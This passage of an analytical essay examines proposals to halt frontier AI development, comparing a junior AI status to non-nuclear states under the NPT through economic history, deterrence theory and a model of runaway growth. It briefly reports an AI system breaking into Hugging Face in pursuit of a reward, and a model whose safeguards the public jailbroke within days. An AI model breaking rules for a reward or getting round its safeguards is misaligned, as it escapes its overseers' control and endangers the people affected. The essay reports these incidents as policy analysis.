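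To enforce the limits, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for forbidden training. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what they were doing. One way to restrict chips to running finished models is to connect them with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

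Limits on computation would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could produce it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI chips and more efficient training of general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would exempt work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and they think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

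People could keep using the AI they already had, so a hospital or bank would lose future improvements but not its existing models. But if somebody had already trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously that capable. By October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering, so the offer of continued use has probably become harder to keep.

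### Equal limits and unequal starting points

The halt would have to bind both the United States and China because neither could usefully stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If only those two countries stopped, the next country might catch up within a couple of years.

Unlike the NPT, MIRI's draft would give no state a legal right to build what others could not. Developers everywhere, whether American, Chinese, Japanese or Kenyan, would have to stay below 10²⁴ operations. Openly unequal limits can cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

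The draft's rules on who runs the agreement are much less equal. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that carries it out. The two could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Japan would be junior to China under these rules, and a Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Osaka would need a Chinese official's signature. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where power in AI lies, and they leave room for more members on the council.

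Leaving would also be harder than leaving the NPT. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

A common objection to any halt is that it freezes existing leads, and several parts of the draft would do this. An American company that had trained a frontier model before the agreement took effect could keep using it, but a Japanese company that started afterwards could not legally use enough computation to match it. The starting date would work rather like the NPT's cut-off of 1 January 1967. Sales of chip-making equipment between members would need both American and Chinese consent, so Washington could continue to keep the best machines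 from China. The research limits would prevent China from designing better AI chips to compensate. Members also could not teach or host restricted research, so countries with few experts would struggle to train more.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This is only partly right, because the United States would keep its existing advantage but give up most of its chance to extend it. For a junior state, a lead that mostly stops growing is much better than one that keeps growing. Japanese banks, for example, could strengthen their defences against attackers whose AI was barely improving. Over time, a country's position would depend more on how well its engineers and firms used the existing models, the factor Ding's theory of diffusion emphasises. MIRI also suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping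 poorer countries with the cost of monitoring, but the draft gives very little detail on how much the richer members would have to provide.

### Pausing only after a warning

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let frontier development continue unless inspectors found a serious danger. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a computation threshold above which government AI safety institutes would test models repeatedly during development. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and the United States and China would have to join. Some rival plans would let an international laboratory develop systems too dangerous for anyone else to build, but the proposed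 treaty has no such exemption.

They let the institutes choose the threshold. The proposals they reviewed for international agreements set the starting point for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousandfold difference suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

If AI proves manageable, the world would give up much less under this treaty than under MIRI's, because companies could keep improving their models. But the treaty relies on tests to detect the danger in time, and Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would rather stop early, because a dangerous system that already exists is much harder to control than one nobody has trained.

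The conditional treaty would also do little about junior status. As long as the institutes found nothing alarming, American companies could keep extending their lead. Japan might not be able to check their models itself. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so they expect institutes to rely on each other's results.

### Starting with the middle powers

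Neither the US nor China is close to accepting a halt. Alex Capri argues in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that both have chosen national advantage over cooperation, and that this leaves middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere to build international safety rules.

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager have proposed starting with an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its people. The European Union and India together could roughly meet both thresholds. Members would accept inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them.

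Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. They would all impose the penalty at the same time, so that an angry superpower could not easily single out any one of them. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The researchers hope that, as the coalition grew, each superpower would see that it could isolate the other by joining.

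The coalition would be weakest at the start, when it most needed to impress the superpowers. The United States alone accounts for more than 20 percent of the world's output. Restricting American AI services would also hurt the members' own firms immediately. The researchers themselves expect that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept enormous losses for a chance of total victory. The threat of force is also hard to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that even the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, and most middle powers have no nuclear weapons.

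### How a halt would end

A country gives up much less by joining a halt that ends in five years than by accepting permanent inferiority. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how arms-control and environmental treaties end and found that they mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave, and that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled.

Finke assumes that China and all NATO countries have signed an agreement capping the computation used to train AI, and that the United States leads China by about seven months. In this scenario, governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time but fear it about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. That last assumption is far from present policy. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at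 one in three or higher, while President Trump's view of AI is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

On these assumptions, Finke recommends a five-year halt. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to respond.

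Good conditions for ending a halt are hard to write in advance. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A fixed date is easy to check, but it is unrelated to how dangerous AI still is, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Some countries might also try to prolong a halt after the danger had passed because it suited them.

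An invented example shows how much the length of a halt matters. Suppose a country grows by 2 percent a year without new AI, 5 percent with the best AI, and 4 percent as a permanent junior. If it accepts a five-year halt and then grows by 5 percent, its income overtakes what it would have been as a junior about fifteen years after the halt begins, and stays ahead. At these growth rates, breaking even always takes about three times the length of the halt, so a thirty-year halt would take about ninety years. The calculation counts only income, and it assumes that the country gets the best AI when the halt ends, which depends partly on whether it can restart its own development.

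MIRI's draft sets no end date for the halt, which Scher and colleagues think might last for decades. They suggest lifting it only after researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and have agreed on which methods work. An open-ended halt is safer than Finke's five years if the danger is real, but for a country that doubts the danger, it could mean giving up a generation of growth.

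### If the danger is overstated

The political scientist James Fearon, one of the doubters, contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with the research organisation RAND. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to the claim that an unimaginable danger must be unlikely, but it gives no reason to think this particular danger is likely.

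If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would also have time to notice and correct mistakes. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that developing advanced AI faster could stabilize relations between the great powers. If she is right, a halt would delay security benefits as well as economic ones.

The direct evidence is limited. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good reason to believe that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. But OpenAI investigated and published a technical report the following month, so it had not lost control in the sense that MIRI fears. The 10 percent figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every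 task. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

If the sceptics are right, a halt would make every country give up something valuable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

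A government could see some advantage in a halt without believing that AI might cause extinction. Scher and colleagues expect support from people who worry more about mass unemployment or unstable relations between states. A sceptical Japanese government might sign because a halt would stop the American lead from growing, which would give an equally sceptical American government a reason to refuse. Each could then suspect the other of letting its interests shape its view of the danger.

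## What giving up nuclear weapons cost non-nuclear economies

Many of the Germans and Japanese who faced the choice of forgoing nuclear weapons expected to lose a good deal by it, though people who warn against junior status in AI often assume that states lost little. While the superpowers were drafting the NPT, many West Germans suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union had made a deal at their country's expense. In February 1967 the American embassy in Bonn reported that "raging" was not too strong a word for the debate.

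### What Germans and Japanese feared

On 1 March 1967 Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, sent the secretary of state a secret memo titled *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967). One reason he gave was the worry that countries that built bombs would gain technological spin-offs for their civilian industries, and that West German companies would miss out. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, supported the treaty in principle, but he told parliament that his government wanted to be sure the treaty would not widen the technology gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries.

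Brandt also thought the civilian nuclear industry could suffer if the treaty stopped it from using nuclear explosions to dig canals. The United States offered to carry out such explosions for other countries, and Article V of the treaty later promised this service. Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, thought the offer only confirmed that non-nuclear states would have inferior status. Governments offered only remote access to frontier AI might well feel the same.

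Some politicians and scientists expected inspectors from Communist countries to steal industrial secrets. Others thought Moscow could hobble West German industry by claiming that its civilian projects were secretly military. Western officials replied that a country could refuse any particular inspector.

Two experts who had worked together on Germany's wartime nuclear project disagreed about the treaty's effects. Early in February Karl Wirtz, who specialised in reactor technology, told the cabinet's defence council that the lack of spin-off would not damage West German research on peaceful nuclear energy. Most of the ministers present were reportedly relieved. On 21 February the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the Christian Democrats' members of parliament that the treaty would harm both industry and research.

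Hughes took these objections seriously but thought the strongest feelings were about rank. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so the treaty added little to its obligations. But many Germans hated the idea of ranking below Britain and France permanently. Grewe said that his country had put up with the existing inequalities in the hope that they were temporary, and that the treaty would make them formal and permanent. Hughes still expected West Germany to sign, because refusing would suggest that it wanted the bomb. It signed in November 1969, soon after Brandt became chancellor.

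Other governments had similar complaints about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italian officials spoke of "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for twenty-five years without knowing what would happen in the region.

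Japan took even longer to decide. The diplomatic papers in Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* show how worried Japanese companies were. They planned to build many commercial reactors in the 1970s, and executives from Toshiba and other firms joined officials in preparing for talks with the Americans in November 1967. At those talks, Japanese industry complained that the IAEA's inspections did not necessarily protect its secrets, but the American side saw no problem.

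Some Japanese diplomats wanted to use their country's signature as a bargaining chip. In July 1969 Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, advised his government not to sign. He thought Japan could trade its signature for concessions on other matters, including the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. He also suggested that if Japan and West Germany both refused, they might use their ability to build the bomb to make the nuclear states give up their weapons.

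Japan signed the treaty in early 1970 but did not ratify it for another six years. By 1974 its opponents included the nationalist right, which objected that Japan would lose its freedom to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Communist Party, which predicted permanent subordination to the United States. Reikichi Nozawa, an engineering professor, still expected industrial secrets to leak through inspections. The foreign ministry replied that a Japanese bomb was unrealistic and that ratification would help secure American reactor fuel. It also argued that disarmament would eventually remove the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has not happened. Parliament approved the treaty in May 1976, and Japan ratified it on 8 June.

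### Incomes with and without the bomb

If these critics were right about spin-off, the countries without nuclear weapons should have fallen behind Britain and France. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *International Comparisons of GDP per Capita and per Hour, 1960–2011* (2012) allows a fair comparison because it adjusts for inflation and differences in local prices. The incomes below are in 2011 US dollars per head.

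| Country | Nuclear weapons | 1960 | 1979 | 1990 | 2011 | Growth per year, 1979–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany (all Germany in 2011) | No | 12,352 | 22,589 | 27,971 | 39,186 | 2.0% |
| Sweden | No | 13,936 | 23,628 | 28,936 | 41,316 | 1.9% |
| Japan | No | 6,109 | 19,551 | 29,679 | 34,294 | 3.9% |
| South Korea | No | 1,537 | 5,517 | 11,985 | 30,254 | 7.3% |
| Britain | Yes | 11,879 | 18,981 | 24,779 | 35,688 | 2.5% |
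| France | Yes | 11,272 | 23,547 | 28,546 | 35,133 | 1.8% |

Japan's income per head was about half of France's in 1960 and slightly higher than France's in 1990. South Korea's rose from 14 percent of the French level in 1960 to 86 percent in 2011. Both countries started far behind and could copy what richer ones already did, so their growth is weak evidence of how forgoing nuclear weapons affected their economies.

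The European countries make a better test because they started closer together. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all ratified the NPT in 1975 or 1976, so the years from 1979 are the most relevant. From then until 1990, the four European economies grew at similar rates. Britain grew fastest and France slowest, and both had nuclear weapons. From 1960 to 1990, France rose from 9 percent below West Germany to 2 percent above it while building its own nuclear force. Neither building nuclear weapons in France nor forgoing them in West Germany did visible economic harm.

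These figures could still hide a small cost. If giving up nuclear weapons had slowed West German growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, income would have been about 3 percent lower after thirty years. Nobody could separate a loss of that size from the effects of oil prices, strikes or exchange rates. But the comparison does rule out damage on the scale that Weizsäcker's listeners had reason to fear.

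Giving up the bomb did not make countries rich either. In Our World in Data's *GDP per capita, 1950 to 2019*, South Korea's income per head was 38 times as high in 2019 as in 1950. Kenya's rose by 158 percent, and that of the Democratic Republic of Congo fell by more than half. Neither African country ever had a nuclear weapon. The best-known countries that prospered without nuclear weapons mostly already had strong industries, or a state capable of building them.

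### What the bomb may have cost Pakistan

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972 and first tested a bomb in 1998. *The Economic Cost of A Nuclear Weapon* (Mayberry, 2023) estimates how much richer Pakistanis would have been without the programme. It uses a method called synthetic control, in which a weighted mixture of other countries stands in for a Pakistan that never started the programme. The mixture was chosen so that its income per head closely followed Pakistan's from 1950 to 1972. If the programme had made no difference, the two incomes should have stayed close after 1972 as well.

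Between 1973 and 1997, Pakistan's income per head averaged $718 a year less than Mayberry's mixture of other countries predicted it would have been without the nuclear weapons programme, a shortfall of 27.8 percent. The result held up when Mayberry ran the same calculation on other countries and when countries were left out of the mixture. If it is right, Pakistan lost far more by building a bomb than West Germany or Japan could plausibly have lost by going without one.

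The estimate counts the lasting effects of other events in Pakistan at the time as part of the cost of the bomb. In December 1971, Pakistan lost a war with India and, with it, East Pakistan, which had held more than half of its people and became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started the nuclear programme, also nationalised heavy industry in 1972 and the banks two years later. Applying the same method to other countries can show that Pakistan's shortfall was unusual, but not which of the shocks of 1971 and 1972 caused it.

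The size of the estimate is also suspicious. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) distinguishes the money a government pays for nuclear weapons from their full economic cost, which includes what the country gave up to get them. Pakistan keeps its nuclear spending secret, but the programme probably took only a small share of the military budget. That whole budget was about 6 percent of national output for most of this period, so direct spending cannot come close to explaining a loss of 27.8 percent. Most of the loss would have to come from reduced investment, trade or foreign aid.

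Aid may explain part of it. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979 and again in 1990. In between, it gave Pakistan billions of dollars because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth in Pakistan*, Khilji and Mahmood (1997) generally found that a heavier defence burden went with slower growth between 1972 and 1995. But the relationship ran in both directions, and their figures cover all military spending, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

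It is somewhat unclear what the 27.8 percent measures. The published article gives it as the average shortfall over 25 years, but Mayberry's dissertation, *The Political Economy of Demilitarization*, gives it as the shortfall after 25 years. If the gap opened steadily, an average of 27.8 percent means that Pakistan's growth was more than 2.5 percentage points a year slower than it would otherwise have been, whereas a final gap of that size means about 1.3 points.

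India's experience is a reason for caution about attributing either figure to the bomb. India also built nuclear weapons, yet its income per head grew by 606 percent between 1950 and 2019, against 264 percent in Pakistan, according to Our World in Data. The nuclear programme may well have hurt Pakistan, but Mayberry's number is better read as the cost of everything that went wrong there after 1971.

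### The punishment most states avoided

Japan and South Korea weighed going without nuclear weapons against the consequences of defying the United States to get them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions has worked mainly by deterring governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Since Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have rarely stopped programmes already under way.

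Governments consider the risk of sanctions before starting a nuclear weapons programme. A country that depends on American trade and protection has a lot to lose, so it doesn't start one. The countries that do are mostly isolated, care less about American disapproval, and continue despite sanctions. Anyone who looks only at sanctioned countries will therefore conclude that sanctions fail. Miller supports this argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

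In 1975 South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The United States threatened to hold up loans for a power reactor and to reconsider the military alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase early the next year. Its later growth depended heavily on exports to the United States, so building a bomb might have done its economy serious harm. Forgoing nuclear weapons looks like a small economic sacrifice partly because the United States had attached such heavy penalties to pursuing them.

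Iran gives some idea of what such a break can cost. In *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes*, Spruk (2026) used synthetic control to compare Iran with a weighted mix of countries on normal terms with the West, drawn from a pool of twelve that included Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam. He dates the break to 2006 and 2007, when Iran sped up uranium enrichment and rejected a negotiated compromise. From then until 2024, Iran's GDP averaged about 24 percent below that of the mix, and its income per head 15 percent below. A related method gave gaps of 13 percent for GDP and 17 percent for income per head.

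The evidence on total output is stronger than the evidence on income per head. Spruk repeated the calculation for each of the twelve comparison countries as if it had also confronted the West. Iran's GDP shortfall at the end of the period stood out clearly, but for income per head, nearly two-fifths of the comparisons gave results at least as bad as Iran's.

Spruk set out to measure the effect of confrontation as a whole, including sanctions, diplomatic isolation and the risk that deters investors. Even a solid estimate of that effect would not show what a nuclear weapon costs, because during these years Iran was a member of the NPT and had no bomb. Foreign investment collapsed, corruption got worse and the rule of law weakened. Spruk found no clear rise in military spending as a share of output, so Iran's losses probably did not come from heavy spending on weapons.

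Making peace with American allies seems to have had the opposite effect. *The Economic Dividends of Peace* (Kovac and Spruk, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation and estimates that Egypt's income per head in 2011 was 82 percent higher than it would have been without the Camp David Accords of 1978. Jordan's total output was 75 percent higher than predicted after its 1994 treaty with Israel. Neither country had given up nuclear weapons. Gains this large probably include the effects of American aid and much else that followed the treaties, but they suggest that good relations with Washington can matter a great deal to an economy, whatever a country's nuclear policy.

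### Alliances, trade and small armies

Several things that usually went with giving up nuclear weapons could explain the growth of Japan and West Germany. Both lived under American protection, sold their goods in rich countries and could spend less on their armed forces than they would have needed to alone. Mayberry studied trade between pairs of countries over 140 years and found that countries that join a formal defence pact usually reduce their military strength and trade more with their allies, and that the gain in trade is larger when they cut their forces.

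He also found that countries that demilitarised had incomes 15 to 20 percent higher after twenty years. But he counted only countries that had also become less aggressive or violent, so some of the gain may have come from peace. A country can also give up nuclear weapons while keeping a large conventional army.

South Korea faced North Korea across a fortified border, drafted its young men and spent around 5 percent of its output on defence in the late 1970s, when Japan spent about 1 percent. It still grew faster than Japan. Sweden had no formal ally when it abandoned its nuclear weapons research in the 1960s. It designed its own fighter jets and joined NATO only in 2024. A country could therefore grow without nuclear weapons even if it spent heavily on defence or had no formal ally. All four countries traded heavily with the rest of the world, which makes open trade the most likely of these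 explanations, though four countries are too few to prove it.

West Germany's abstention from nuclear weapons was also only partial. The United States stationed so many there that its ambassador, George McGhee, called West Germany "the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to the National Security Archive. Washington kept custody of the warheads, but West German forces had aircraft and missiles that could carry them and trained to use them. American intelligence also estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough material for a bomb within two years. Grewe might have called this second-class status, but it was much better than having neither shared weapons nor the ability to build its own.

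### Ukraine

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory without a comparable ally. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range warheads and thousands of smaller ones there. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and money for dismantling the missiles. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

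The Budapest Memorandum required its signatories to consult one another if questions arose about their promises, but it did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and in February 2022 it invaded the whole country. Tens of thousands of people died, millions fled, and the war shrank Ukraine's economy by more than a quarter in the first year.

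Ukraine did not have a working nuclear deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine had excellent missile engineers but could not make replacements for ageing warheads. If it had tried to take control of the weapons, it might have lost Western aid while its economy was collapsing, or brought on a Russian attack much earlier. These problems count against the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1993 argument that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because conventional forces would not be enough to hold off Russia, even though the invasion made that argument look prescient.

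Ukraine gave up the chance of a deterrent, and nobody can know what that chance was worth. Comparisons of growth rates capture this kind of loss poorly, because most countries never suffer it and the few that do may lose almost everything. A state without a reliable ally should give the risk more weight than Japan or West Germany had to.

### Why the technological fears proved wrong

The critics of 1967 were right that military research could help civilian industry. The pressurised water reactor, the most successful type of power reactor, came out of the American programme to build nuclear submarines. But the American company Westinghouse licensed its design to Siemens in West Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan. It also licensed the design to France, whose own weapons programme had not produced a better one. Britain developed its first power reactors from those it had built to make plutonium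 for bombs, and sold only two abroad.

Countries without nuclear weapons then became serious competitors in selling reactors. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors and the technology for making nuclear fuel. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates chose a South Korean group over a French one to build its first four reactors. The United States gave up on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1977 without digging any of the canals that had worried Brandt.

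Wirtz was right about the technology and Grewe about the politics, since the inequality did become permanent in 1995. By then Germany had the largest economy in Europe, and most Germans no longer minded the inequality.

Germany could tolerate its lower rank partly because nuclear technology turned out to matter little to the rest of its economy. Designing a warhead taught engineers almost nothing that would help them build a better car. Reactors mainly produce electricity, which a country can also get from coal, gas or wind. The NPT also let non-nuclear states develop and sell reactors, so they could keep a civilian nuclear industry.

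An AI bargain could not separate military from civilian uses so easily, because banks and factories would want to use the same system it banned.

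## Whether an advantage levels off or keeps growing

Countries with nuclear weapons soon reached a point where more of them added little safety. In the 1980s the superpowers together held more than 60,000 warheads, while Britain and France each relied on a few hundred. If AI works the same way, a state could stop at a good level and not mind how far ahead the leader went. But if every advance in AI makes the next one easier, the position of a state that stops will get worse each year.

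### Why a few warheads can be enough

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes two ways of dissuading an attacker. A country can defend itself so well that an attack would fail, or it can threaten a punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Defenders have to keep up with the forces they may face. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fight one another. A missile aimed at a city only has to survive until its owner launches it, so it stays useful even after the enemy builds a better one.

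Waltz tested this on China, which then had a small, crude nuclear force. A 1979 study estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers, and concluded that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that locating virtually all of them was not good enough. The ten largest Soviet cities held about a quarter of the country's industry, and he thought no political aim was worth losing even a few of those cities. In his view, once a country can do that much damage, further weapons are useless.

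McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, made a similar argument in 1969. Analysts might treat tens of millions of deaths as acceptable, but he had never met a political leader who would. A leader would see the loss of one city to one hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder, and the loss of ten as a disaster without precedent.

The returns on additional warheads fall quickly. Suppose each warhead has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target. The chance that all *n* warheads fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Twenty warheads give an 88 percent chance and 50 give 99.5 percent. Another 950 would add only half a percentage point.

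American planners found that damage levelled off too, though at much higher numbers. Robert McNamara's analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry, 400 would destroy 76 percent, and 1,600 would destroy 77 percent. By then hardly any industrial targets would be left. McNamara used these figures in his annual statements to Congress, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Yet in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he said that the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons.

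The diplomats who finished the NPT also believed that a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) traces several of the treaty's terms to this belief, including the right to leave. A threatened state that left would need dozens of weapons, not thousands. But minimum deterrence is an argument for having a few weapons rather than none. The first few add the most safety, so a country like Japan gave up the most valuable part of an arsenal and depended on its ally for that protection.

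### The case for having more

In 1958, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter had already attacked the idea that a few bombs were enough. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* considers a country that relies on ten hydrogen bombs for retaliation. The bombs would deter an attacker only if they could reach their targets, however terrible the damage sounds, and he thought that bombers at ten separate bases would be unlikely to get through even if they had very strong shelters.

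His objection changes the arithmetic considerably. If each warhead has a 1 percent chance of surviving and arriving, 20 warheads give only an 18 percent chance of at least one arriving, and 50 give 39 percent. The country would need about 460 to reach 99 percent. The formula also assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. An enemy that learned to track submarines could find them all at once, and building more of the same kind would then help very little.

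In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal is useful even when both sides can retaliate. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. The side with more weapons expects to suffer less in a war, so it can tolerate more risk. Across 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way, even after Kroenig allowed for conventional forces. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, estimates that states with larger arsenals are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

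Todd Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, dispute this. For a study in the same journal issue as Kroenig's, they had collected more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to give something up. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. A nuclear weapon cannot seize a province intact, and using one would severely damage the attacker's reputation and perhaps provoke retaliation, so the target can reasonably doubt the threat.

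The two studies may both be right, because Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had the bomb with states that did not. The results also depend on which disputes become crises. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), a state with a vastly smaller arsenal usually gives way before a crisis begins, unless its survival is at stake. The states that stand firm are therefore unusually determined, so the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap in arsenals grows. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that nuclear crises differ too much for any single rule to cover them all, which would explain why some studies find a large effect and others find none.

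China's recent buildup is hard to reconcile with minimum deterrence. It had roughly 300 warheads in 2019 and now has about 620, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite pictures of its northern deserts. If each warhead had a 10 percent chance of arriving, 300 were already far more than China needed. If the chance is 1 percent, 300 warheads give a 95 percent chance that at least one arrives, and 620 give 99.8 percent. Chinese planners may be more pessimistic than Waltz about American missile defences and precision weapons. They may also want the bargaining advantage that Kroenig describes, particularly in a war over Taiwan.

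*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies showing that nuclear states have kept trying to make their rivals' forces vulnerable, which they have little reason to do under Waltz's theory. Even so, a nuclear lead doesn't produce a larger one, because a country can't use its warheads to design or pay for more. A better AI model can help design its successor and bring in money to pay for it.

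### How one economy could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson analyzes how far such a feedback loop might go. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a larger economy doesn't increase its relative lead over a smaller one growing at the same rate. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson's argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do mental and physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn higher output into more workers, because children take two decades to grow up.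 With AGI, it could spend the extra output on more chips and robots, which would produce enough to pay for still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, the growth rate is *kY*, so the economy adds *kY*² each year. Starting from size *Y*₀, its output after *t* years is:

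*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If two countries have sizes 1 and 2 and *k* is 0.01, the smaller initially grows at 1 percent a year and the larger at 2 percent.

| Year | Smaller country | Larger country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
| 49 | 1.96 | 100 | 51 |

After 49 years the smaller country is nearly twice as rich as it was at the start, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from a third to about 2 percent. The larger country's output rises only from 2 to 6 times the smaller's in the first 40 years, then to 51 times in the next nine. A government looking at the figures in year 25 might reasonably think it had little to worry about.

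In year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before land, energy or the laws of physics slow growth. Davidson thinks that period could be long enough to matter. For one country to produce nearly everything, its economy would eventually have to double every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that the most advanced technology could double both AI labour and physical equipment in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and their projections of national income vary widely.

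### What could stop it

The two countries in the example don't trade. Countries that do trade share in each other's growth, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country gained the new technology at the same time and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

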